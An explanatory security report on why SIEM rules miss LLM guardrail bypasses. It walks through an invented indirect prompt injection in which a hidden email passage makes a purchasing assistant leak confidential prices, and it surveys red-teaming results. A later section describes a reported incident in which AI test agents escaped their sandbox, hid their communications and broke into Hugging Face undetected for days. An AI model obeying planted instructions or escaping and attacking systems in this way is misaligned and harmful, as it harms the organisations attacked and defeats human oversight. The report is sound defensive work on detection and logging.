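# Why standard SIEM rules miss LLM guardrail bypass, and what LLM logs should record

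## How a SIEM rule works and how an LLM application handles a request

Security information and event management (SIEM) software gathers logs from many systems in an organisation and raises alerts when events match rules. Security teams use it to detect stolen passwords, malicious programs and data leaving the network. Many of these organisations now also run applications built on large language models (LLMs), programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers and operators limit what these models may do, but people keep finding wording that gets past the limits. SIEM rules mostly miss these bypasses because they consist of ordinary text sent over a connection that the organisation has authorised.

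### From log line to alert

When an employee mistypes a password, the login server logs the time, the account name, the network address of the employee's computer and the outcome. A small program on the server forwards a copy of this log entry to the SIEM, which also receives entries from firewalls, laptops, mail servers and business applications. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) treats this central collection as a large part of a SIEM's value, since without it an investigator has to log in to each machine and collect the records by hand.

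The SIEM then parses the line, splitting it into named fields. One product may store an address under "src_ip" and another under "sourceAddress", so someone has to map both to a common name before a single rule can cover them. Timestamps from different time zones must also be converted to a common one. A rule that tests a field finds nothing where no source has filled that field in. It also misses events from machines whose logs are not collected. In the Australian agency's example, an organisation collects logs from ten of its twelve directory servers (the machines that hold its user accounts), so its SIEM can't detect what happens on the other two. A team can't simply send every log, because most vendors charge by the quantity of logs, and the agency advises against using a SIEM as a general store for logs with no security value.

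A detection rule is a stored query that the SIEM runs on its collected events on a schedule, often every few minutes. When events meet the rule's condition, the SIEM creates an alert for an analyst to investigate. The cause may be someone guessing passwords, or it may be a forgotten script that still uses last month's password, in which case the alert is a false positive. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a flood of false positives leads to "alert fatigue", in which analysts miss real incidents or get to them late. A rule can also miss real incidents. If its query no longer fits the network, it returns nothing, and a team can easily take the empty result to mean that nothing is wrong.

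### Four families of rule

Elastic, which sells a widely used SIEM, lists seven rule types in *Choose the right rule type*. This report groups them into four families: pattern, threshold, sequence and anomaly.

A pattern rule fires on a single event whose fields have particular values. For example, a rule from Elastic fires when the Windows program vssadmin.exe runs with "delete" and "shadows" among its arguments, a command that erases backup copies of files. Rules that compare addresses or file signatures with an external list of known threats are also pattern rules.

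A threshold rule raises an alert when the number of matching events reaches a set limit. *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks in Generative AI Systems* (Alshammari and Alsaleh, 2026) treats one failed login as harmless but a hundred from one user within sixty seconds as a sign of compromise, though failures alone show only an attempt. The version in Elastic's *Threshold rules* selects events whose category is "authentication" and whose outcome is "failure", groups them by source address, and raises an alert for any address with a hundred or more. It runs every five minutes and covers the last six, so consecutive runs overlap by a minute and any sixty-second burst falls wholly inside the period covered by at least one run. Because Alshammari and Alsaleh's example counts per user and Elastic's counts per address, the same hundred failures could trigger either rule without triggering the other.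 A threshold rule can also require a minimum number of distinct values. Elastic's rule for port scanning, in which someone probes a machine for open services, requires at least fifty connections from one address and at least twenty-five different ports.

Sequence rules, which vendors also call correlation rules, match events that occur in a particular order. Elastic's *Multiple Logon Failure Followed by Logon Success* fires when several failed logins and then a successful one come from the same source address, a pattern that successful password guessing would produce. Elastic's *Event correlation (EQL) rules* gives another example, which links the start of a program to a network connection it then opens by matching the running program's identifier in both events. If two log sources have no identifier in common, the SIEM cannot join their events, even though it holds both. Sequence rules can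 also detect a missing event, such as a login with no logout within a set time.

An anomaly rule uses a statistical job that models normal behaviour and scores departures from it, so nobody has to define the bad pattern in advance. The rule fires when a score reaches a chosen threshold. Elastic's *Machine learning rules* describes a scale from 0 to 100 and an example rule that alerts at 75 when a Linux machine runs a program that is rare on that machine. Other typical targets are unusual login times and odd volumes of transferred data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that establishing a baseline takes at least several weeks, and that if an intruder is already inside, the baseline may include their activity as normal. A simpler rule type in Elastic's list fires the first time a value appears, such as a country from which nobody has logged in before.

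The families can work together, and a rule can draw on several log sources. Nearly everything in these examples is an address, a name, a time, an outcome or a count, whereas most of what passes through an LLM application is prose.

### From question to answer in an LLM application

The model only takes in text and returns text. Conventional software does the rest. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a typical arrangement in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. An orchestration library, which is code that coordinates the steps, connects the model to outside data sources, such as documents, databases and web pages, and to applications that can call other services, generate emails or do calculations.

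To handle a request, the application first places a system prompt ahead of the conversation so far and the user's new message. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions, written by the application's operator in plain language, about what the model is for and how it should behave. In an example from NIST, a user asks a financial assistant about a company's net income, receives a figure, and then asks for "their" operating cash flow. The word "their" makes sense only because the application sends the earlier exchange to the model again with the new question.

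Before the call, the software may also search a document store and add passages that seem relevant. This step is called retrieval, and applications built on it are called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) applications. For the financial assistant, retrieval adds two documents about the company's results. The software selects passages at the time of the request, based on the question, so the operator cannot know beforehand exactly what text the model will receive. The full text sent to the model is called the assembled prompt. It contains the system prompt, history, retrieved text, tool descriptions, any tool results, and the user's message, which may be only one line.

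The model's output may be an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for software to do something, such as run a database query or send an email. The orchestration code, not the model, carries out the tool call, using the account and permissions the operator has given it. It then adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. An application that repeats this loop until the task is finished is called an agent. A single user request can therefore lead to half a dozen model calls, each with a different prompt.

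Filters may check the user's message on the way in, the model's output on the way out, or a tool call before it runs. Some search for keywords or measure how improbable a string of text is. Others are language models that the developer has trained or instructed to label text as harmful or acceptable. NIST considers these models useful as extra assurance, but notes that they can also be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor.

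Larger organisations often send all calls to models through a gateway, a single service where they can log and filter the traffic. Alshammari and Alsaleh's test system puts a gateway in front of a small model, Phi-3 Mini. They had to build the feed that sends structured records from the gateway to Elastic's SIEM. As they point out, a SIEM cannot correlate LLM interactions with anything until some component sends it records of them.

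### Guardrails and the ways past them

A guardrail is anything that a developer or operator puts in place to keep a model within set limits. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers combine safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring after release, so that the failure of one does less damage. Some guardrails are tendencies the model learned in training, such as refusing certain requests. Another is the system prompt, which is only text. A filter is separate software that returns a verdict. That verdict can be logged directly in a field, but a refusal by the model is ordinary text that something else has to recognise as a refusal.

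A guardrail bypass is an interaction in which the model does what a guardrail exists to prevent. The term describes an outcome, while most other terms in the field describe attempts. NIST, for example, uses "jailbreak" for an attack in which the user of a model tries to get round restrictions on its output. If the model refuses, there has been a jailbreak attempt but no bypass. A bypass can also happen without an attempt. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, notes that a user may alter a model's behaviour inadvertently. A rule that detects attempts would therefore raise alerts on different, though overlapping, events from a rule that detects bypasses.

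Prompt injection is text that a model follows as an instruction against its operator's intent. In direct prompt injection, the user types the text. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives inside something the application reads, such as a document, a web page, an email or the result of a tool call. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the term to 2022. It gives an example of indirect injection in which a job candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve it. The model may comply because it has no firm boundary between data and instructions. The attacker never uses the system directly, and NIST observes that the person harmed is often the application's legitimate user.

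OWASP and NIST define jailbreaking and prompt injection slightly differently. OWASP treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Under NIST's definition, direct prompt injection requires the user's instructions to be combined with higher-trust instructions, such as a system prompt, so jailbreaking a model that has no such instructions seems to fall outside it. For detection, the label matters much less than where the text entered the application, because a log of what users typed will not contain an instruction that arrived in an attachment.

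It is hard to say how common any of this is. OWASP's list of the main risks to LLM applications, in its August 2026 edition, ranks prompt injection first for the third year running, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that few recorded incidents involve it. OWASP (2026) says the edition draws on thousands of real AI security incidents, but that total covers every kind of risk. The low count of recorded injections could mean that the attacks are rare, or that few organisations keep records that could show them.

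### The mail assistant

The running example is invented, but it is close to attacks that researchers have demonstrated. NIST cites work in which injected text could make a model inside an email program forward messages to an attacker.

A manufacturer gives its purchasing department an LLM assistant that reads suppliers' emails, searches the company's contracts and can send replies. The assistant's system prompt tells it to answer suppliers' questions about their own orders and to keep contract prices confidential. A supplier emails to ask when an order will be delivered. The body of the email also contains text, hidden from human readers by formatting, that instructs the assistant to include in its reply the prices the company pays competing suppliers.

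A purchasing clerk asks the assistant to deal with the new mail. The orchestration code fetches the supplier's email and adds its full text, including the hidden passage, to the prompt. The model returns a tool call to search the contract store. The assistant's account is allowed to read every contract, so the search returns the competitors' contracts as well as the supplier's, and these go into the next prompt. The model then drafts a polite reply that gives the delivery date and, below it, the confidential prices. A filter checks the draft for abusive language and payment card numbers and finds neither. The model then calls the mail tool, which sends the reply from the company's own address to the supplier, with whom the department corresponds every week.

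This is an indirect prompt injection, and the clerk did nothing wrong. The guardrail that failed was the confidentiality instruction in the system prompt. The filter worked as designed, since it wasn't built to look for prices.

The request involved the components below. Each can keep its own log, in more or less detail, but the SIEM receives only the records someone has arranged to forward.

| Component | Its part in the mail case |
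|---|---|
| Login service | Confirms the identity of the clerk and of the assistant's account |
| Mail server | Receives the supplier's email and later delivers the reply |
| Orchestration code | Assembles each prompt and carries out each tool call |
| Gateway | Passes each assembled prompt to the model and returns the output |
| Model | Produces the search request, the draft reply and the request to send it |
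| Contract store | Runs the search and returns the contracts |
| Filter | Checks the draft and lets it through |
| Mail tool | Submits the reply to the mail server under the assistant's account |

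## Why each type of standard rule misses a guardrail bypass

### What the incident leaves in ordinary logs

Most organisations record logins, network connections, database access and mail delivery. If the manufacturer does the same, the clerk's request to the mail assistant leaves perhaps a dozen log entries, all for activity the company allows.

The login service records that the clerk signed in from the usual computer and that the assistant's account used a valid credential. The firewall records the time, address and number of bytes for several connections from the application's server to the model provider, but encryption hides their content. The application's web log shows status code 200, the HTTP code for success, for each call. The contract store records a search by an account that has permission to search. The mail server records one message received from a known supplier and one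 sent to the same address.

The hidden instruction is in the body of the supplier's email, and the prices are in the body of the reply. A mail server's log normally lists a message's sender, recipient, time and size but not its body, so a rule that runs on the log can't pick out these two messages. An investigator who already suspected them could open them in the mailbox.

In a 2026 post on monitoring AI systems, Microsoft describes a similar case. An email agent asks a research agent to look something up, the research agent returns a web page containing hidden instructions, and the email agent forwards sensitive documents to outsiders. The usual health metrics (uptime, response times and error rates) show "no failures, no errors, no alerts". Microsoft is discussing these metrics, not SIEM rules, but a SIEM that receives only these metrics has no more information about the attack.

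The cloud provider's own logs may not help either. AWS customers can call models through a service called Amazon Bedrock. AWS's audit log, CloudTrail, records who called which model, when and from where, but none of the text, according to Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · AI Practitioner*, a set of AWS practice questions. A separate feature stores the prompts and responses, but AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* states that it is off by default and, even when turned on, does not capture calls made through certain endpoints.

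### Pattern rules

A pattern rule needs a value that stays the same from one attack to the next. Elastic's rule for deleted backup copies has one because vssadmin.exe accepts only a fixed set of commands and rejects synonyms. A language model can follow the same instruction in many wordings, so the supplier could have phrased the hidden passage differently, and a query written for one wording would not match the next.

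Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, calculate that a passage of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) can take (10^5)^50, or 10^250, different forms, assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Nearly all of these are gibberish, and even the attacks that people write on purpose mostly fail. Only about 2% of the distinct entries in two public competitions achieved their aim. They also argue that successful injections follow a fairly small number of recurring strategies. That may help someone who is training a classifier, but it does little to improve a stored query, since two texts can share a strategy without sharing any words.

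David C's post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains why developers can't simply repair the model instead. Many people with web security experience think of prompt injection as a new kind of SQL injection, a comparison he considers dangerous. SQL is a language for querying databases. In a SQL injection, someone types a piece of SQL into a web form, a carelessly written program pastes it into its own query, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command.

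Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database engine handles instructions and data differently. A language model receives the system prompt, the clerk's request and the supplier's email as one sequence of tokens, and predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can mark external text as data or train the model to prioritise the operator's instructions, and David C accepts that these measures make attacks harder. But he thinks they impose a distinction that the model itself doesn't make, so there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. Damianakis and Psounis call prompt injection "not solvable, only containable" and report that OpenAI has publicly taken the same position.

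If nobody can remove the underlying confusion, defenders can only look for attacks one by one. David C warns against doing this with deny-lists, which block content that contains known bad phrases. Attackers can rephrase in infinitely many ways. A SIEM pattern rule that searches prompts for suspicious phrases is also a deny-list, except that it raises an alert instead of blocking the prompt.

*From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026) offers such a rule as a starting point for analysts. The rule is a short list of keywords, and its documentation lists researchers discussing jailbreaks as a likely source of false positives. It may well catch someone who pastes in a famous jailbreak, which is useful, but it would match the supplier's email only by chance. TechInformed reports that Microsoft's incident guidance includes rule templates for jailbreak attempts in Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM. The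 paper's justification for its rule, that the rule packs supplied with SIEM products do not yet cover LLM application logs, is therefore not true of every product.

Fixed-string rules can work better on the output side, when the protected data is itself a fixed string. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secret credentials into a system prompt and had an automated attacker try to extract them, with ten attacks per round. A defence that screened the attacker's messages failed in round 39. A simple check that blocked any response containing text from the system prompt prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks.

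Most of the people who wrote the paper work for Swept AI, which sells tools for verifying such defences. A bigger problem is that the test counted a leak only when text from the system prompt appeared word for word in the response. The check blocks exactly those responses, so a score of zero was close to guaranteed. The principle still works reasonably well for a password or an access key, which is a distinctive string. It works less well for a contract price, because the same number may be a competitor's confidential price in one email and a delivery charge in another.

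### Threshold and sequence rules

A threshold rule fires when an event repeats unusually often, which a single planted document doesn't cause. The mail case involves one incoming email, one request from the clerk, one search and one reply. The assistant calls the model several times, but it does that for every email.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can mislead a model by controlling part of a single email, file, web page or similar item. In the public competition it describes, 464 people made about 272,000 such attempts against 13 models. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for the most resistant to 8.5% for the least. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model's final answer also gave the user no sign of it, so a security team can't count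 on users to report what the rules miss.

The competition probably overstates the danger of any one email. Contestants could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they wanted from the model, while an outsider usually knows neither. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound. The low success rates also seem to give a threshold rule a chance to detect repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about twelve on average against the weakest model and about two hundred against the strongest.

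A failed injection rarely produces a record of failure. A mistyped password leaves "failure" in the outcome field, but when an injection fails, the assistant reads the email, ignores the hidden passage and answers the supplier's question, so the logs show a normal request. A failed tool call is an exception. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an attack before it works, so he advises teams to detect and respond to failed tool calls and failed API calls (requests from one program to another), which could reveal an attack early. This is good advice, but it depends on the attacker practising on the organisation's own system.

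Splunk publishes a threshold rule for Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machines. The rule flags a possible jailbreak attempt when the same source sends several requests that take a long time to process. Splunk notes that complex questions, long documents, batch jobs and overloaded hardware can cause false alarms. The rule can also miss attacks, because processing time is only loosely related to what the model was asked to do, and a short passage hidden in an email needn't slow it down.

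Sequence rules need an order of events that is unusual in itself. A rule for the mail case could look for an external email arriving, the assistant reading contracts, and a message leaving for an external address. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports guidance by specialists from AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, that risk concentrates in much the same combination: an agent that has access to sensitive data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. The purchasing assistant does all of this every time it answers a supplier, so the rule would fire on each routine question about a delivery date, and the analysts would soon switch it off.

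A sequence rule also needs a way to join the events. SC Media's *Why context rules in the AI era*, a commentary, describes an organisation that keeps prompts, model calls, tool calls and policy decisions in separate systems, so investigators have only fragments. At the manufacturer, the contract store logs the name of the assistant's account and the mail server logs a message number. If five clerks use the assistant at once, all their searches and replies carry the same account name, and an analyst has little besides timestamps to tell them apart.

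The same gap affects attacks that a user types over a long conversation. Microsoft points out that each turn may look harmless until the model produces what it should have withheld. A rule can correlate the turns only if the application writes the same conversation identifier into every record.

### Access rules and the confused deputy

Organisations also write permission rules, which can belong to any of the four families. One rule may fire when the contract store denies a read, and another when an account opens far more files than usual. In the mail case, the first rule doesn't fire because the assistant's account is allowed to read every contract.

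Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone induces a program (the deputy) to use privileges they lack on their behalf. The supplier could not have opened a competitor's contract, but the supplier's text led the assistant, which had access, to open it. Programmers can usually correct a conventional confused deputy, for example by making the program check whom it is acting for. David C argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", because nothing inside it reliably separates the text of the person it serves from a stranger's. He concludes that designers should assume the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

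The access log names the account that performed the search, and perhaps the clerk whose request started the task, but it has no field for the supplier, whose text caused the search's outcome. Running the assistant under the clerk's own account would not change much. Microsoft (2025) lists unintended actions with the user's credentials among the possible effects of indirect injection, and a purchasing clerk may well have permission to read all the contracts.

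Two proposals would narrow the permissions. Help Net Security reports guidance that an agent should be able to fetch only the records that the person it acts for could fetch through the normal application. This protects the contracts only if the clerk's access is narrow. David C passes on a stricter idea from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whichever party's information it is processing. While handling the supplier's email, the assistant could then read only that supplier's contract.

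The stricter design would also help detection. An injected attempt to read a competitor's contract would fail, and the store would log a denied read, which an access rule matches. Access rules work only for boundaries that the organisation enforces, because a boundary that is only written in the system prompt never produces a denial.

### Anomaly rules

An anomaly rule can detect an attack only if the attack changes something in the rule's baseline. Ordinary logs provide a baseline for how many calls the assistant makes, how many bytes they contain, what hours it runs and who it emails. In the mail case all of these are normal, even the recipient.

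One measurement, the number of documents returned, might have been unusual. If most questions about deliveries return a single contract, a search that returned six or seven would stand out. To detect this, the contract store would have to log that number, and somebody would have to build a baseline for this kind of request. Microsoft recommends baselines for how often an agent calls its tools, how much it retrieves, how many tokens it uses and how its answers score in quality checks. An organisation that has never collected these fields can't build a baseline after the incident.

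Analytics built to model human users do not carry over to AI agents, according to guidance reported by Help Net Security, so a security team can't reuse its employee baselines. An AI coding tool that starts many processes at once will look anomalous to an older detection system, even though both are working as designed. The guidance calls for collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning the rules, starting with the riskiest agents, but Help Net Security notes that those agents keep running during that time. Model updates can also change an agent's behaviour, so some departures from the baseline will be unrelated to attacks.

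Even a good baseline of counts can miss harmful actions that resemble the agent's current work. Dziemian and colleagues deliberately chose actions like these. In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and the injected text gets it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The harm lies in which message the assistant marked. Marking messages as read is ordinary for a mail assistant, so the number and type of tool calls could be the same as on any other day.

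### Refusals that look like successes

The rules covered so far check for signs of the attack. Rules could instead check the guardrail's outcome, much as Elastic's login rules check the outcome of each login, but status codes make this difficult.

Unlike a login server, a model provider often reports a refusal as a success, because the service received a valid request and returned a valid response. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists the values of "stop_reason", a field in every successful response from its Claude models. They include one for a finished answer, one for a tool call, and one for a refusal. Anthropic warns developers that a refusal arrives with status code 200 and that monitoring built only on error rates won't detect it.

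To count refusals, a team must therefore have its gateway or application log the field from each response. Even then, a model may decline part of a request in ordinary prose, and the field may show only that the model finished its answer.

Unlike some other providers, Azure OpenAI returns error code 400 (bad request) when its content filter blocks a prompt, according to Microsoft's documentation. An existing rule that counts errors by source would catch a user who repeatedly triggers the filter. It would also count requests that are faulty for other reasons, unless someone adds the detailed error message to the log.

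Refusals and blocks show where a guardrail held. In the mail case, the model refused nothing and returned two tool calls, one to search the contracts and one to send the reply. Each would have the same stop reason as a legitimate search or reply.

### The silence of a fooled guardrail

A separate filter has the same weakness and is more misleading. It can write an event when it recognises and blocks an attack, but it has nothing to report when it mistakes an attack for harmless text. Many teams forward only a guardrail's alerts to the SIEM because allowed requests vastly outnumber blocked ones, so their SIEM records only the attacks that the filter blocked.

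Suppose a company receives a hundred injections in a year and its filter stops ninety. The SIEM raises ninety alerts, all for attacks that did no harm, and none for the ten that got through. The next year the attackers improve, and the filter stops only fifty out of a hundred. The number of alerts falls from ninety to fifty, which could be mistaken for an improvement because nobody can tell from the alerts alone whether there were fewer attacks or more successful ones.

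Recording the filter's "allow" decisions as well would at least leave a trace of the ten. This often requires extra configuration. On Bedrock, guardrail evaluations reach the audit log only if the customer sets it to record that type of event, according to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*. Even then, an "allow" for the supplier's email would look the same as one for any other email.

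These missed alerts matter more if guardrails fail often. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers for most of them reported attack success rates near zero.

Later tests found lower but still substantial attack success rates. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares a range of defences on one small model. The strongest fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and attacks that adjusted to the defence succeeded 41.8% of the time. The gap between the two kinds of attack was smaller on a second model, at 11.5 percentage points.

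The newest models are much better at resisting attacks, at least those written by people. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report that attacks from the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They also tested seven models against an automated attacker in 100 scenarios. The most robust, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted the attacker in 87 scenarios when it had 150 tries at each, and in 66 when it had up to 320. Three models with downloadable weights resisted it in only one scenario each.

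Google DeepMind ran these tests with the filters that normally protect its Gemini models switched off, and the attacker's goal was usually a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task. The percentages therefore show how readily a bare model follows planted instructions, and a complete product should do better. In a smaller comparison on the older Gemini 3.6 Flash, with Google's external defences switched on, a weaker attacker still succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. A security team with a current model and a good filter can expect most injections to fail, but it can't treat an absence of block events as evidence that none succeeded.

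### Missing data and missing meaning

Some of these failures come from missing data, which better logging can fix. The manufacturer's ordinary logs lack the text of the prompts and responses, the list of contracts the search returned, the filter's "allow" decisions and any identifier linking the steps of one task. David C advises logging enough to identify suspicious activity, which may include the model's full input and output and its use of tools and APIs. He adds that a team should first work out how an attacker might corrupt the system, what the attacker would want from it and what normal operation looks like. Microsoft (2026) likewise warns in its guidance on prompt abuse that manipulation through ordinary language can leave "no obvious trace", and that attempts to reach sensitive information can go unnoticed without proper logging.

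Missing data is an old problem for SIEMs. Help Net Security's *A hollowed out data layer is making CISOs fly blind into AI attacks* (2026) cites a report by the security company Picus that attributes half of all detection rule failures to gaps in log collection, based on more than 160 million simulated attacks in live environments. The figure comes from a vendor and covers attacks in general, so the share for LLM applications could be quite different. It may well be higher, because prompt logging is off by default on a major platform.

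Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* is a standard pattern rule that fires when someone deletes or changes the setting that stores prompts and responses. It works because AWS gives each of these actions a fixed name in its audit log. It can't help a company that never turned the logging on, because there is no change to detect.

Other failures occur because rules can't interpret what the logs contain. Even if the manufacturer had logged the hidden passage, the search, the contracts and the reply containing the prices, a rule could not have detected from these records that anything was wrong. Email text that asks for prices may be a supplier's legitimate question, and a reply can properly quote prices from that supplier's own order but not from a competitor's. To identify the breach, someone has to compare the reply with the contracts and with the system prompt's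 instruction to keep prices confidential.

A person can do this for one incident, but not for every email the assistant handles. A second model can try to do it for all of them, but it has the same problem that Nasr and colleagues found in the detectors they tested. Many successful injections contain nothing obviously harmful, and a detector can't flag them without also flagging considerably more innocent text.

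Organisations can supply some of the missing meaning by labelling data in advance. If every contract were labelled with its supplier's name, a rule could compare the names on the retrieved contracts with the recipient of the reply. That rule would have fired in the mail case, but it would also fire whenever a broad search returned a competitor's contract that the assistant left out of its answer, because a record of what the model read doesn't show what it disclosed. Existing rules may still catch what a misled agent does next, such as downloading files in bulk. The table below compares what each kind of rule needs with what the mail case provides.

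| Rule family | What it needs | What a bypass supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | A string or value that recurs from one attack to the next | Wording that can change without limit |
| Threshold | Many matching events in a short time | One email and one reply; failed attempts that mostly leave no failure record |
| Sequence | An unusual order of events and an identifier that joins them | The normal order of the assistant's work, in logs with no common identifier |
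| Anomaly | A baseline of measurements that the attack changes | Normal times, volumes and recipients; no history for the fields that might differ |
| Access rules (any family) | A denied request or an account acting outside its permissions | A permitted search and a permitted email from an authorised account |
| Rules on guardrail events (any family) | A block, a refusal or an error code | A success code and an "allow" decision, or no event at all |

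## What existing rules do catch once an AI agent acts

A language model can act only through other software. That software has to start a process (a running program), read the disk or open a network connection, and operating systems and cloud services can log all of these actions. The log entries look much the same whether the model is following a clerk's request or a hidden passage in an email. This is the best argument that a SIEM can detect some attacks on AI systems. If a rule detects an agent stealing a password, the security team can shut the agent down without knowing what anyone told the model.

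The actions themselves are also familiar. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written after an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, describes the attacker's speed and autonomy as new, but not its moves. It advises defenders to watch credentials and machine identities (the accounts that programs use).

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could find and exploit software flaws. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. The attack ran from 9 to 13 July, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026).

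In this incident, OpenAI had already loosened the models' restrictions for a test, and nobody manipulated the models into bypassing them. OpenAI's statement, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*, describes the models as having "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes". According to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, OpenAI had also switched off its production safety classifiers. The incident therefore can't show whether a SIEM would detect a jailbreak or an injected instruction. It does show what security software can detect after an agent starts to act, which would probably be similar if an attacker had misled the agent.

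According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's anomaly detection uses a language model to separate signals that deserve attention from the daily noise in its security telemetry. It flagged the compromise by correlating several of these signals. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the breach before OpenAI made contact. Hugging Face had none of OpenAI's prompts to search, and it still didn't know which model had attacked it when it published the disclosure.

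That is good evidence for people who defend the SIEM, but a language model did part of the work. A team with the same logs and only stored queries might have done worse. An attacker can also influence the text that a triage model processes. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports Cloudflare tests in which planted text changed models' conclusions about malicious code.

The size of the later reconstruction is weaker evidence because it relied on the attacking agent's logs, which most victims will never get. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length, puts the number of recovered actions at about 17,600. Investigators retrieved the agent's logs from an outside server that the agent had taken over, rebuilt the actions from them, and then matched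 the actions with Hugging Face's platform logs.

Many of the actions also took place outside Hugging Face's infrastructure. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a technology company's summary of the follow-up, lists 4,914 actions in the first two days, when the agent was mainly escaping from OpenAI, setting up its communications and doing reconnaissance. According to Hugging Face, the agent spent roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face's infrastructure.

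Even the recovered logs were hard to read. The agent had encoded much of its data, and a plain scan found only a quarter of the exposed secrets, according to noze. A rule that searches for clear-text passwords would have had the same problem. Hugging Face used language models to analyse the logs in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process real attack commands, so it ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines.

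### Alerts that nobody acted on

Hugging Face did not respond quickly to the signs of attack its systems detected. Hatagale reports in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that the company's security software correlated signals from the SIEM and from its monitoring of running programs into a coherent picture of an attack, but failed to raise the alert's severity or page the on-call staff. Tech Trenches also reports that the software correlated the signals but alerted nobody on call. noze agrees that the SIEM and other layers produced signals whose severity stayed too low, but says that nothing correlated them while the attack was running. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face credits correlation with flagging the compromise, which fits Hatagale's account better, although the correlation may have come late.

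Some signals seem to have waited over the weekend for someone to look at them. The agent's busiest day was Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 actions by noze's count. On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week" and had since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. The disclosure doesn't give the time of the first alert, so the length of the delay is unclear.

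Earlier signals were probably too weak to page anyone. Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, says the reconnaissance appeared as low-confidence probes, each below the threshold for escalation. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem that Hugging Face's team reviewed, recommends planting fake credentials and systems, which an agent can't easily tell from real ones. Pattern rules work very well for fake credentials, because each one has a fixed value and no legitimate use.

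OpenAI also had a warning, according to the summary of its technical report in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026). On 27 June, twelve days before the attack on Hugging Face began, a monitoring tool raised an alert for port scanning inside the test environment. Responders correctly traced it to the evaluation and found that the agents were using a shared server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call engineer advised that there was no need to stop the run. A serious investigation began only on 4 July, when the agents' traffic took the server down.

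At both companies, conventional monitoring picked up the agents' activity but the response failed, which a new detection rule would not have fixed. Elsewhere, the monitoring seems to have failed. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three in which a model had reached the open internet and compromised a real organisation. Two of the three victims had not noticed. It also reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre believes models released before March 2026 would usually set off obvious alerts, but only where an organisation has strong monitoring and can respond. The case for relying on a SIEM also depends on having that monitoring and ability to respond.

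### Elastic's rules for outcomes

Elastic matched the published account of the intrusion to detection rules in its own products. It recommends concentrating on four outcomes, reasoning that an agent can easily vary its commands and move between servers but still has to take certain steps to advance.

One outcome is an unexpected child process, meaning a program that another program has started. A web server or a program that processes uploaded files normally starts only a few other programs, and the same ones each time. If it starts a command shell or a download tool, someone may be running their own code through it. Elastic's rule "Suspicious Child Execution via Web Server" looks for this. To use such rules well, a team first has to list the programs it runs that process files from strangers.

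Existing rules can also catch an agent collecting credentials. Programs often keep passwords and access keys in files or in environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts. Elastic has rules for programs that gather these variables or search files for several kinds of secret at once. Its "GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files" rule applies specifically to AI tools.

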